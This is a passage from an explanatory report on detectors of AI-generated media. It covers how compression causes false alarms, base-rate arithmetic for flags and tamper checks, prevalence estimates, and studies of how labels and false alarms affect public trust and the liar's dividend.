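JPEG compression can make detectors miss AI-generated images, while JPEG AI compression can make them flag real images as AI-generated. These false alarms are most worrying at 0.5 bits per pixel, because the compressed pictures still score 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of visual similarity to the original. Even at 1.0 bits per pixel, one detector flagged 97% of real pictures. The three tools for locating edits also performed worse. At 0.12 bits per pixel, TruFor's F1 score fell from 0.66 to 0.37, and its maps marked many untouched areas as edited.

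None of the three platforms that Dell'Anna and colleagues measured used JPEG AI, so these are warnings about a format that platforms may adopt. If a platform did adopt it, detectors could wrongly flag every photograph it re-encoded as AI-generated, and people already dismiss some genuine photographs as AI-made.

Bergmann and colleagues propose a way to tell images compressed with JPEG AI from AI-generated ones. JPEG AI rounds its internal code to fixed steps and image generators don't, so a detector can test for the rounding. They prefer such a test to a retrained network partly because an analyst can explain it in court.

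Phones and platforms also use neural networks to sharpen or denoise photographs, and there is reason to expect the same problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, compared the energy in real and generated pictures at each level of detail. In real photographs the energy declines steadily towards the finest detail, while in generated pictures it rises again at the finest levels.

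The proposed explanation is that a network alternates between filtering, which can only strengthen or weaken existing patterns, and a nonlinear step that creates new ones. For example, squaring a ripple of frequency k produces one of frequency 2k, since cos²(kt) = ½ + ½cos(2kt). Over a few layers, this moves energy into the finest detail. Removing the nonlinear steps from an autoencoder nearly eliminated the upturn, and using random instead of trained weights made it much weaker.

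The upturn also appeared in real photographs passed through an autoencoder, with no generation involved. The paper argues that conventional camera processing doesn't cause it, because steps like brightness correction and denoising aren't a chain of trained layers. That argument doesn't cover phones that denoise with a neural network, or YouTube's machine-learning enhancement of Shorts.

Direct measurements are scarce. In the test by Dell'Anna and colleagues, the six detectors passed 97% to 100% of the original photographs of varied scenes, some of which had been through AI-based enhancement. This is mildly reassuring, but the detectors had been trained on photographs from the same collection, and there is no separate figure for the enhanced ones. Cannas and colleagues expect that once neural networks process most media, detectors will have to identify the purpose of the processing, and whether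 a network was used will matter less.

### Training on processed pictures

The most common remedy is to compress, blur and resize some of the training pictures. This helps detection but doesn't by itself keep false alarms down. In the Facebook test, R50-ND and CLIP-D, which were trained on JPEG-compressed pictures, still detected 80% to 85% of the StyleGAN2 faces, while P2G, which wasn't, detected 2%. But MISLNet, which was also trained on compressed, blurred and rescaled pictures, flagged more than half of the real photographs.

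Tuning a detector on pictures like those it will judge seems to help more. DRCT reached 89.6% accuracy across RRDataset's three conditions after tuning on part of the collection. Its published version scored 60.5% in the later comparison with CuRe. The tests also differ in other ways, but tuning probably accounts for much of the gap. Fact-checkers get pictures from many sources that nobody can sample in advance, so the lower figure may be more realistic for them.

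Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector with a fifth of its training pictures in JPEG AI format. Its false alarm rate on JPEG AI files fell from 61% to 25% at 0.5 bits per pixel and from 96% to 65% at 0.12, but it missed 19% of AI images in their original format, up from 15%. The drop of more than half at 0.5 bits per pixel is larger than Bergmann and colleagues suggest when they say that retraining doesn't drastically reduce false positives, but a detector that flags a quarter of real photographs is still unusable for most purposes.

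Newer methods change what the network learns. Li and colleagues, who identified the block-edge problem, add a second task, telling compressed pictures from uncompressed ones, and train the main network to make that task harder, which discourages it from relying on compression traces. CuRe trains on blends of a real and a generated picture and has the network predict the proportions, which gives it more detailed feedback than a yes-or-no label. It averaged 89.7% balanced accuracy over ten benchmarks, compared with 84.5% for the next best detector.

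### Weighting a score by picture quality

A detector's score means less on a damaged copy. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* proposes a correction called QuAD, which adjusts for this without retraining the detector. Separate software first estimates the quality q of the copy from its pixels. QuAD then replaces the detector's raw score l with

log [ P(l | q, generated) / P(l | q, real) ],

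the logarithm of how much more likely that score is for a generated picture than for a real one of the same quality. The researchers model both probabilities as bell curves whose centre and width change with quality.

Suppose that on high-quality copies real pictures score −4 on average and generated ones +4, each with a standard deviation of 2. A score of +2 then gives a log-likelihood ratio of (36 − 4)/8 = 4, or odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of AI. On poor copies the averages might be 0 and 1, with the same standard deviation. A score of +2 then gives (4 − 1)/8 = 0.375, or about 1.5 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

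QuAD adds up the corrected scores of all the copies of a picture that a web search finds, so good copies dominate the total. The tests used six detectors and two collections. One collection contains 1,100 source images with 124 artificially processed copies of each. The other contains 9,646 copies of 162 images that had spread online, 87 real and 75 generated. The table shows the average balanced accuracy of the six detectors.

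| Method | Artificial copies | Copies found online |
|---|---|---|
| One copy chosen at random | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Largest copy | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Copy with the best estimated quality | 77.3% | 66.1% |
| Plain average of all copies | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| QuAD | 81.6% | 70.3% |

Choosing the earliest copy online, which fact-checkers often look for, gave a score of 67.3%. Choosing the largest copy can be worse than choosing at random, because someone may have enlarged a badly damaged one. The best single detector, B-Free, improved from 78.4% to 86.1% on the online copies, while one of the six detectors got slightly worse.

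The researchers also scored the stated probabilities, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and answering "50% likely" for every picture would score 0.69. On the online copies, the uncorrected detectors did worse than that, averaging 1.44 with one random copy, while QuAD averaged 0.63. This is the more important gain for anyone worried about false accusations, but 0.63 is only slightly better than 0.69, so the detectors provide little information about pictures that have circulated widely.

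QuAD adds up the scores as if the copies were independent evidence, which can produce an overconfident verdict for a picture with many copies. The researchers acknowledge that the copies are not independent. The sum also assumes that real and generated pictures are equally common.

QuAD always gives a verdict, but its corrected score would make it easy to abstain. In the example above, a rule that abstains unless the odds reach 20 to 1 either way would flag 0.3% of real pictures among the high-quality copies and leave about 10% undecided. Among the poor copies, the rule would flag only pictures scoring above 12.5, more than six standard deviations above the average for real pictures, and would leave nearly all the copies undecided.

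## What an alarm means when most files are innocent

A flag is much weaker evidence where AI-made files are rarer than QuAD assumes, because even a small error rate on the many genuine files produces a lot of false flags.

Suppose a hypothetical platform receives 100 million uploads, 1% of them AI-made, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 900,000 of the 1 million AI-made files and 990,000 of the 99 million genuine ones, so only about 48% of its 1.89 million flags are correct.

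That share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If π is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The table varies one number at a time. All the figures are invented.

| AI-made share | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900,000 | 990,000 | 48% |
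| 30% | 1% | 27,000,000 | 700,000 | 97% |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 900,000 | 99 | 99.99% |

In their review, Jia and colleagues work through the first row and conclude that a detector's accuracy on a balanced test set poorly predicts its performance in use.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged file is AI-made are π/(1 − π) multiplied by TPR/FPR. Only the second factor depends on the detector. It is 90 in the first row, and multiplying it by the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives roughly even odds. For 99% of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine file in 11,000.

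In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, the detector DRCT flagged 4.9% of real images as AI-generated after they had been shared. At that false alarm rate, only 16% of its flags would be correct if 1% of the images it checked were AI-generated, and 89% if 30% were.

This is also why a detector's score shouldn't be read as the probability that a file is AI-made. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which covers the mathematics of text detection, gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of the others. About 16% of its flags are correct if 1% of essays are AI-generated, and 95% are correct if half are, but which case applies can't be determined from the essay.

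### Tamper alarms

The same arithmetic gives worse results for tamper checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million marked files are in circulation. Editors have altered 1,000 of them, and platforms have re-encoded 60% of the other 999,000, or 599,400 files. An exact check, such as a hash or a fragile watermark, raises an alarm for every edited or re-encoded file. A semi-fragile check catches 80% of the edits and raises false alarms for 0.5% of the re-encoded files.

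| | Exact check | Semi-fragile check |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files flagged | 1,000 | 800 |
| Re-encoded files flagged | 599,400 | 2,997 |
| All alarms | 600,400 | 3,797 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.17% | 21% |
| Edits missed | 0 | 200 |

The semi-fragile check removes 99.5% of the false alarms, but nearly four in five of the alarms it still raises are false. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.13% of re-encoded files.

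Even a false alarm rate of 0.5% is hard to achieve when a verifier tests thousands of blocks in each picture. If a platform compressed pictures more heavily than the designer expected and the rate rose to 5%, the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 21% to under 3%.

Passing either check is evidence that a file is unedited. Every file that passes the exact check is unedited, though only 399,600 files pass. Of the files that pass the semi-fragile check, about one in 5,000 has been edited, compared with one in 1,000 of all files.

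### How common AI-made files are

Applying the formula to a real platform requires the base rate. Nobody has a count of AI-made files among all uploads, and the available estimates measure quite different things.

Some estimates of how much content is AI-generated come from the companies that make or host it. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures disclosed by AI video companies to estimate that about 6.2 billion AI videos are made a year, 3.8 billion of them with Grok Imagine. It measured only about 133 million of these directly, by crawling the public feed of OpenAI's Sora for 54 days and watching a counter on the video company HeyGen's website for 90. This method has no false positives because it uses no detector. But it counts videos that were generated, and nobody knows how many of them were posted.

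The music service Deezer runs its own detector on everything it receives. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), AI-generated tracks made up more than half of daily deliveries at the peak in June. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams, partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations.

The software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 (21%) of the first 500 Shorts it was shown as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. None of the first 16 were AI-generated, and the share rose steadily after that, so the result depends on how long the viewer scrolls as well as on what people upload.

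Most other estimates count the items a detector flagged. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that 12% of images and 1.4% of texts in posts about the 2024 US election were AI-generated. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 2.5% for Reddit posts and roughly 40% for news contributions on Medium and Quora. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

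These base rates run from 1% to over 50%. Across that range, the positive predictive value (PPV) of an ordinary detector goes from poor to good, so a base rate borrowed from another platform or medium is close to useless.

### Correcting a detector's count

An estimate based on flags inherits the detector's errors. The share of files flagged, q, is

q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

and solving for the base rate gives

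π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The invented platform's detector flags 1.89% of uploads, nearly twice the true share of 1%. Putting 1.89% and the two error rates into the formula gives exactly 1%. But at low base rates, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed false positive rate. Assuming a rate of 1.5% would give an estimate of 0.4%, while assuming 0.5% would give 1.6%.

The 12% figure for images on X is the share that the chatbot model GPT-4o flagged as AI-generated, uncorrected for its errors. Chen and colleagues first tested the model on 1,200 AI images and 1,200 others, where it reached an F1 score of 0.96. That score doesn't show how many of the errors were missed AI images and how many were false positives. If all of them were missed AI images, the corrected share on X is about 13%. If all of them were false positives, GPT-4o flags about 8% of real images, so the corrected share is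 only about 4% and roughly two in three flags on X were wrong. The test images also didn't come from election posts, so the error rates on X could lie outside this range.

Test results can be a poor guide to a classifier's error rate on real posts. The text classifier also had an F1 score of 0.96. If its errors were evenly split, it would flag about 4% of human-written posts, but it flagged only 1.4% of all posts. Its false positive rate on real posts must therefore have been below 4%, though the count alone isn't enough to determine how far below. If the rate was 1.4%, there may have been no AI-generated posts at all.

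Visokay and colleagues ran their AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web. Thirty of the snapshots date from before 2022, when language models wrote very little of the web, so nearly every flag on those pages is a false positive. The team had set their main detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered by website, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

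As a check, the researchers ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged, so the main detector's flags were almost certainly errors. The researchers estimated the true positive rate from labelled collections, let the error rates vary by type of page, and included the remaining uncertainty in the final estimate, which ranges from 22.9% to 24.4%.

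Correcting a raw count for detector errors can raise it as well as lower it. The main detector found about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text in collections it hadn't been trained on. With that rate and 4.5% false positives, the raw count is too high when the true share of AI text is below about 14%. Above that share, it is too low because missed pages outnumber false flags.

The same method should work for pictures, since platforms and archives hold plenty of photographs that predate image generators, though these would first have to go through the platform's current processing. Rates from a benchmark are no substitute. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) set each of several video detectors to flag 5% of the real clips in its own benchmark, and every detector flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one other collection of real video.

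### Checking only suspicious files

The hypothetical detector scans every file. Suppose users instead report half of the AI-made files and 1% of the genuine ones, and the platform checks only those. The queue then contains 500,000 AI-made files and 990,000 genuine ones, a base rate of 34%. The detector correctly flags 450,000 files and wrongly flags 9,900, so 98% of its flags are correct.

Checking only the files that users report halves the number of AI-made files the platform finds. The gain in accuracy depends on users and the detector making different mistakes. Both tend to be misled by photographs that have been shared many times, as tests on RRDataset showed for people and some detectors. If the detector flagged 20% of the genuine files that users report, 198,000 flags would be wrong and only 69% of all flags would be correct.

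*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly recommends limiting checks on calls and other live interactions to high-value decisions. It also notes that the acceptable share of false alarms depends on the response to an alarm. A detector whose alarms are right half the time may be good enough to prompt a call back before a large bank transfer, but blocking routine calls on the same evidence is much harder to justify.

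The right base rate for a single disputed file is often unclear. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review, days after awarding the prize, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Estimating the probability that the story was AI-written from that flag would require knowing what share of the submitted stories were.

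### Joining checks with "or" and "and"

A platform with two detectors can flag a file when either one fires or only when both do. Suppose each detector catches 90% of AI-made files and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones (both rates are invented), 1% of all files are AI-made, and the two detect AI-made files independently of each other. The result then depends on how much their false positives overlap. In the last column, each detector also flags half of the genuine files that the other flags.

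| Rule | AI-made files found | Flags correct, false positives independent | Flags correct, half of them shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 900,000 | 48% | 48% |
| Either | 990,000 | 33% | 40% |
| Both | 810,000 | 99% | 62% |

Requiring two detectors to agree is a very effective way to reduce false alarms if their errors are independent, which can happen in practice. Of 1.77 million old English pages, Visokay and colleagues' two detectors both wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. One detector learned from labelled examples, and the other measured how predictable the text was. The researchers left a third detector out of the estimate because it came from the same developer as the first and the two tended to miss the same AI-generated texts.

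Raising an alarm when either a strong or a weak signal fires is a poor way to combine them. A watermark reader with a false positive rate of one in a million would wrongly flag about 99 of the genuine files. A tool that combined it with the invented detector in this way would wrongly flag about 990,000. A user who sees only "AI detected" can't tell which of the two fired.

More elaborate combinations have the same weakness. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, trained a model to combine the scores of three image detectors and tested it on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. The combined system and the best single detector were each 94.7% accurate. Their published precision and recall imply that the combined system flagged 6.6% of the real faces, while the single detector flagged 0.7%. If 1% of faces were generated, 13% of the combined system's flags would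 be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's. The real and generated faces had different JPEG settings, so neither figure would hold in ordinary use.

The system was also tested on a single-pixel image, for which it could compute only one of its five scores. That score pointed strongly to "real", but the system returned a 99.85% probability of AI because it hadn't been trained on missing scores. None of the 2,080 ordinary test images caused this error, and the system can easily avoid it by withholding a verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector have responded.

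### Many copies of one picture

The calculations so far treat every upload as a separate test, but many uploads are copies of the same picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that copies of one source succeed or fail together far more often than independent files would.

Suppose the 99 million genuine uploads are 9,900 pictures with 10,000 copies each, and the detector gives every copy the same verdict. It still wrongly flags 990,000 files on average, but they are copies of about 99 pictures. The total could easily be 100,000 higher or lower, whereas it would vary by about 1,000 if the files were independent. A platform could see almost no false alarms for weeks and then get thousands in an afternoon because of one news photograph.

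Repeated errors are easier to correct, however. Once a person has cleared a picture, fingerprint lookup can cancel the alarm on all its copies. The risk is that a copy with a small edit will probably match too and be cleared as well.

If the errors differ from copy to copy, as they did with TrustMark's detector, and each copy has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies will be flagged.

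### What a missing mark tells you

When a watermark reader finds nothing, the odds that the file is AI-made should fall by an amount that depends on what share of AI-made files carry a readable mark. Suppose half of AI-made files are marked when generated and 80% of those marks survive processing. The reader then detects a mark in 40% of AI-made files. If it almost never detects one in genuine files, a negative result multiplies the odds by about 0.6.

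| Share of uploads that are AI-made | Share after finding no mark (40% of marks readable) | Share after finding no mark (99% readable) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.4% |

A missing mark would be strong evidence if nearly every generator marked its output and nearly every mark survived. At present, a generator may not mark its output, a platform may have cropped the mark out, or the reader may recognise only one company's marks. Jia and colleagues consider a missing mark or signed record inconclusive outside the participating services.

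The reverse mistake, treating a photograph as suspect because it has no manifest, is just as weakly supported. If 1% of genuine photographs reach the reader with a valid camera manifest and no AI images do, a missing manifest raises the odds that an image is AI-generated by about 1%. A 30% probability, for example, would become 30.2%.

### Whether more AI content makes the problem fade

The first table suggests that false alarms should matter less as AI-made content becomes more common, and its share is rising quickly. AI-generated tracks rose from about 18% of Deezer's daily deliveries in April 2025 to 28% that September and 39% in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Deezer's free AI music detector now works across 20 streaming platforms* (2026). Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

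A higher base rate makes each flag more reliable, mainly by adding correct flags. When the invented platform goes from 1% to 30% AI-made uploads, wrong flags fall only from 990,000 to 700,000. A photographer uploading a genuine picture still has a 1% chance of a false flag. The number of AI-made files that the detector misses rises from 100,000 to 3 million, so a file with no detected mark is less likely to be genuine.

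The increase is also uneven. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, compared with 5.8% of .gov pages. Suppose their main detector had a true positive rate of 72.5% and a false positive rate of 4.5% on both domains. Then 87% of its flags on .com pages would be correct, but only about half of its flags on .gov pages, where a false accusation might do more harm.

On Deezer, AI tracks make up about half of deliveries on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams. A detector that caught nearly every AI track and had a 1% false positive rate would be right about 99% of the time when it flagged a new delivery on a peak day, but might be right only half the time when it flagged a track someone was playing. Deezer says its false positive rate is below one in 10,000, which is low enough for at least 99% of flags to be correct in both cases. It also labels albums instead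 of tracks to reduce errors further.

The false positive rate may rise along with the share of pictures that are AI-made, because phones and platforms increasingly process genuine pictures with neural networks. Even if 30% of all pictures were AI-made, only 47% of flags would be correct at the median error rates that Cannas and colleagues measured after moderate JPEG AI compression.

Tamper alarms don't become more likely to be correct as AI-made uploads increase, because more uploads don't mean more edits to marked files. For half of the exact check's alarms to be correct, people would have to edit 375,000 of the million marked files.

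## What false alarms do to trust

A false tamper alarm can harm a photographer immediately, but its effect on public trust is harder to establish because false alarms could erode trust in three ways. People may disbelieve the genuine picture. They may learn to ignore alarms, including correct ones. Someone caught on a genuine recording may also find it easier to convince the public that it is fake, which the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Researchers have measured parts of the first and third effects, but the argument for the second, alarm fatigue, relies mostly on analogy with other warning systems.

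### Real pictures that people took for AI

In October 2023 the Israeli government posted a photograph of what it described as the burnt body of a baby killed in Hamas's attack. AI or Not, a free online detector, classified the picture as "generated by AI". The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023) reported that a post with a screenshot of that result drew more than 21 million views before it came down. 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reported that Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at Berkeley, found no sign of AI in the photograph.

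The company behind AI or Not later changed its finding to "inconclusive" because the image had been compressed and someone had altered it to obscure identifying details. The company didn't separate the effect of the benign compression from that of the deliberate local edit, but this is still the clearest public case of a detector's owner blaming compression for a false AI attribution. After the correction, the screenshot still showed only the original verdict.

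People also made the mistake without a detector. Volunteers on X wrongly labeled a graphic image from the same war as AI-generated in a note that later disappeared, according to Poynter (2023). Others dismissed a video of a hospital director in Gaza as AI-made, although several sources had filmed the same news conference from different angles. Some of the disbelief would therefore have arisen without the detector, and it is hard to say how much its verdict added.

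Meta's "Made with AI" label failed for a different reason. From May 2024, Meta labelled pictures on Facebook and Instagram when it found standard AI indicators in the file or when the uploader disclosed AI use. Photographers soon found the label on their own photographs. In PetaPixel's tests, using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" triggered the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. The metadata correctly recorded that an AI tool had changed the file, but the label wrongly described the whole picture as made with AI.

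Meta renamed its label "AI info" to cover content made or edited with AI tools, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Under the old system, a photographer whose software recorded the edit in the metadata was labeled, while one who took a screenshot of the same picture, which removes the metadata, would probably have avoided the label.

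The problem has since spread to cameras. Google's Pixel phones merge several exposures, reduce noise and sometimes reconstruct detail, and they attach a C2PA record. X may then label an ordinary snapshot as created with the help of AI, according to Vít's article *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* on the Czech technology site Root.cz. Vít explains the mechanism but does not count cases, so it is unclear how often this happens. In the July 2026 case that Lead Stories exposed, the fault was in the chatbot around the detector.

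Laboratory tests have shown that ordinary file processing can cause false alarms, but it is rarely the cause in documented public incidents. Such incidents more often involve metadata or careless wording, perhaps partly because those causes are easier to trace. A photographer can reproduce a metadata label in minutes but can't easily show that a platform's compression pushed a detector over its threshold.

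### Whether a label makes people doubt true content

The most direct experiment on mislabelling is in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, 1,354 people in the US and the EU saw 24 simulated social media posts, each with a picture and a claim, and said whether they believed each claim. Half the pictures were human-made and half AI-generated, and half the claims shown with each kind were true. One group saw no labels. A second saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI picture and on nothing else. For a third group, one in three human-made pictures carried the label and one in three AI pictures didn't.

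| Post | Effect of labels on correct judgements, compared with no labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | More correct |
| True claim, AI picture | Fewer correct |
| False claim, human-made picture | Fewer correct |
| True claim, human-made picture | No detectable difference |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. They found a true story less believable when its illustration had an AI label, even a correct one. The labels helped only a little with false claims illustrated by AI pictures. Participants rejected 84.9% of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't, so the label prevented about one mistaken belief in six.

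Overall, labels made people slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones. Their average score for this ability, where 0 means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. For someone with no bias towards either answer, that is a drop from about 59% correct to 58%. The difference was barely statistically significant.

Comparing the second and third groups on human-made pictures tests the effect of false AI attributions. Belief in true claims with these pictures did not fall significantly when some of the pictures carried a false label. This is limited reassurance, because only two of the six posts had the false label. If it had cut belief in those posts by six percentage points, the group's average would have fallen by just two. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suspect that they had too few trials.

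Other experiments suggest that false labels make genuine content somewhat less credible. Altay and Gilardi's study of news headlines, as summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that an AI label reduced trust even when the headline was true or a person had written it. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. Hameleers and Marquart found a similar loss of credibility when somebody maliciously attached a misinformation label to authentic content. Li and Yang, however, found that AI labels had no significant effect on the perceived accuracy or credibility of articles.

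These mixed results may partly reflect who took part, because most such studies recruit volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of UK adults, half of whom read a text with an AI label and half without one. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. Labels may also change what people think of a text more than how much it persuades them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages were about equally persuasive whether readers thought an AI model or a human expert had written them, or saw no label.

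People also distrust processed pictures that carry no label, as the RRDataset participants did when judging shared copies of real photographs. Such experiments probably exaggerate everyday suspicion, because half the items are typically fake and participants know they are looking for fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a large listening study, has the same design, with a 50% chance that each clip is genuine.

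### What labels on some items do to the rest

A false label harms the item that carries it, but a labelling system can also change how people see other items. Pennycook and colleagues call one version of this the implied truth effect. When some posts carry misinformation labels, people trust the unlabelled ones more because they assume a fact-checker has passed them.

The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggests the same for AI labels. People who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made pictures, such as an old photograph with a misleading caption. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines. Pictures may differ from text in this respect, but one experiment per medium is not enough to know.

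If labeling some AI images makes unlabeled images more credible, an AI image that has lost its watermark also gains credibility. A system with few false alarms but many lost watermarks could therefore mislead people more than one would expect from its false positive rate.

### Whether people stop listening

Tornado warnings are a useful comparison because about three-quarters of those in the US are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared tornadoes in areas with different histories of false alarms. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. This is consistent with people trusting warnings less after false alarms, although the study observed casualties and not people's decisions.

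Lim, Liu and Egnoto reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), using four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern US. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter or correlate with how many false alarms they thought there were.

People get less feedback on AI labels than on tornado warnings. Someone who shelters from a tornado that never comes learns that the warning was wrong, at least for their street, whereas someone who sees a photograph labelled as AI-made almost never finds out whether the label was right. Experience should therefore teach people less about labels, and their trust in labels probably depends more on publicised errors like Meta's.

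The label survey supports this. In the group whose labels were all correct, 48.9% of participants said they had noticed human-made pictures with wrong labels, compared with 52.8% in the group that had actually seen some. The question may have prompted these answers, but the two figures are close. People report false alarms that didn't happen, so a lower error rate won't necessarily earn more trust.

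Participants kept treating a label as a sign of falsehood, even in the group where a third of the labels were wrong. The experiment was a single session with a median length of ten minutes, so it provides little evidence about the effects of months of exposure. In a survey, by contrast, most participants expected users to lose trust if they discovered errors, even rare ones. In five focus groups with 18 people, some would tolerate the occasional mistake while others wanted none. Dietvorst and colleagues found earlier that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same error.

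On real platforms, most people already skip the details. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) gives figures for 29 days in October 2024, shown here with the rate calculated from them.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled items that users saw | over 360 million | over 330 million |
| Times a label appeared on screen | over 380 billion | over 1 trillion |
| Taps on a label or similar actions | over 26 million | over 60 million |
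| Appearances per action | about 15,000 | about 17,000 |

Alarm fatigue could explain such low interest, but people may also not care whether a holiday picture involved AI. Meta doesn't give the share of wrong labels. If it were only 1%, 3.6 million Facebook items would have been wrongly labelled that month.

If only half of a detector's flags are correct, readers are right to discount them. But they lose useful evidence if they also discount a much more reliable watermark match, which is likely when a platform gives both results the same label.

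### Calling a genuine recording fake

The best evidence on the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents to rally supporters. Participants then rated their support for the politician.

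After text reports, the claim of uncertainty raised support by 0.19 standard deviations in the first study and 0.24 in its replication. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first study, 44% of participants opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after either claim.

Video was much harder to deny. Three of the four comparisons showed no significant gain. The exception was blaming opponents in the replication, which produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers caution that the wording differed, since politicians in the video condition claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, which may be harder to believe than a plain denial that a story is true.

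False claims of misinformation generally did not lower trust in the media, and their effect on belief in the scandal was inconsistent, so some participants may have supported the politician without believing the denial. The claims worked better than silence or an apology, but the researchers describe them only as "at least as effective" as a simple denial. Part of the dividend therefore probably comes from the denial itself and would exist without deepfakes.

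The protection that video offered may be wearing off. Between the two video studies, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. An experiment in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) indicates that politicians may now be able to discredit genuine audiovisual evidence by calling it fake.

Dismissing a real recording as AI-generated can fail badly outside the laboratory. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that an authentic leaked recording was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of his claim and 1.9% expressed trust. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't produce overlapping voices and inside jokes, an argument that weakens as voice generators improve.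 The sample includes only people who chose to comment, so it doesn't measure how many silent readers Ardol persuaded.

Mohamed also examined a recording of Sudan's army chief that was in fact cloned. Most commenters distrusted that too, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. They judged the source, the facts and the politics instead. If this is how people usually decide, they may use a detector's verdict mainly to defend conclusions they have already reached.

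How often false alarms strengthen such denials is still disputed. The politicians in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues did not cite detector results as proof. The October 2023 photograph shows how a false alarm can be used this way. According to DW's *Fact check*, the influencer Jackson Hinkle claimed the picture was fake and attached a screenshot of the AI or Not verdict. But one case doesn't show the size of the effect. Denials also don't depend on a detector. According to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*, the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, a defendant in the January 6 Capitol riot case, argued that the evidence might be AI-generated.

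Lost signals could add to the problem once signing becomes common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as an inference viewers draw from the evidence they have. When most authentic recordings carry a signature, denying a signed one becomes pointless, but viewers have more reason to doubt a genuine recording that lacks one.

Suppose 5% of disputed recordings are fake and none of the fakes is signed. If 90% of genuine recordings arrive with a signature, the chance that an unsigned one is fake is about 34%. Now suppose that 90% of cameras sign, but platforms delete most of the manifests, so only 10% of genuine recordings still have one on arrival. The chance falls to about 5.5%. Viewers who know that most cameras sign but overlook the deletions would overestimate the chance of a fake about sixfold, which would benefit anyone caught on the recording.

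Encouragingly, Schiff and colleagues found in a further experiment that fact-checking can eliminate the gains from a false claim of misinformation. That makes it more important for fact-checkers' tools to come with a correct statement of their limits.

### The dispute over marking everything

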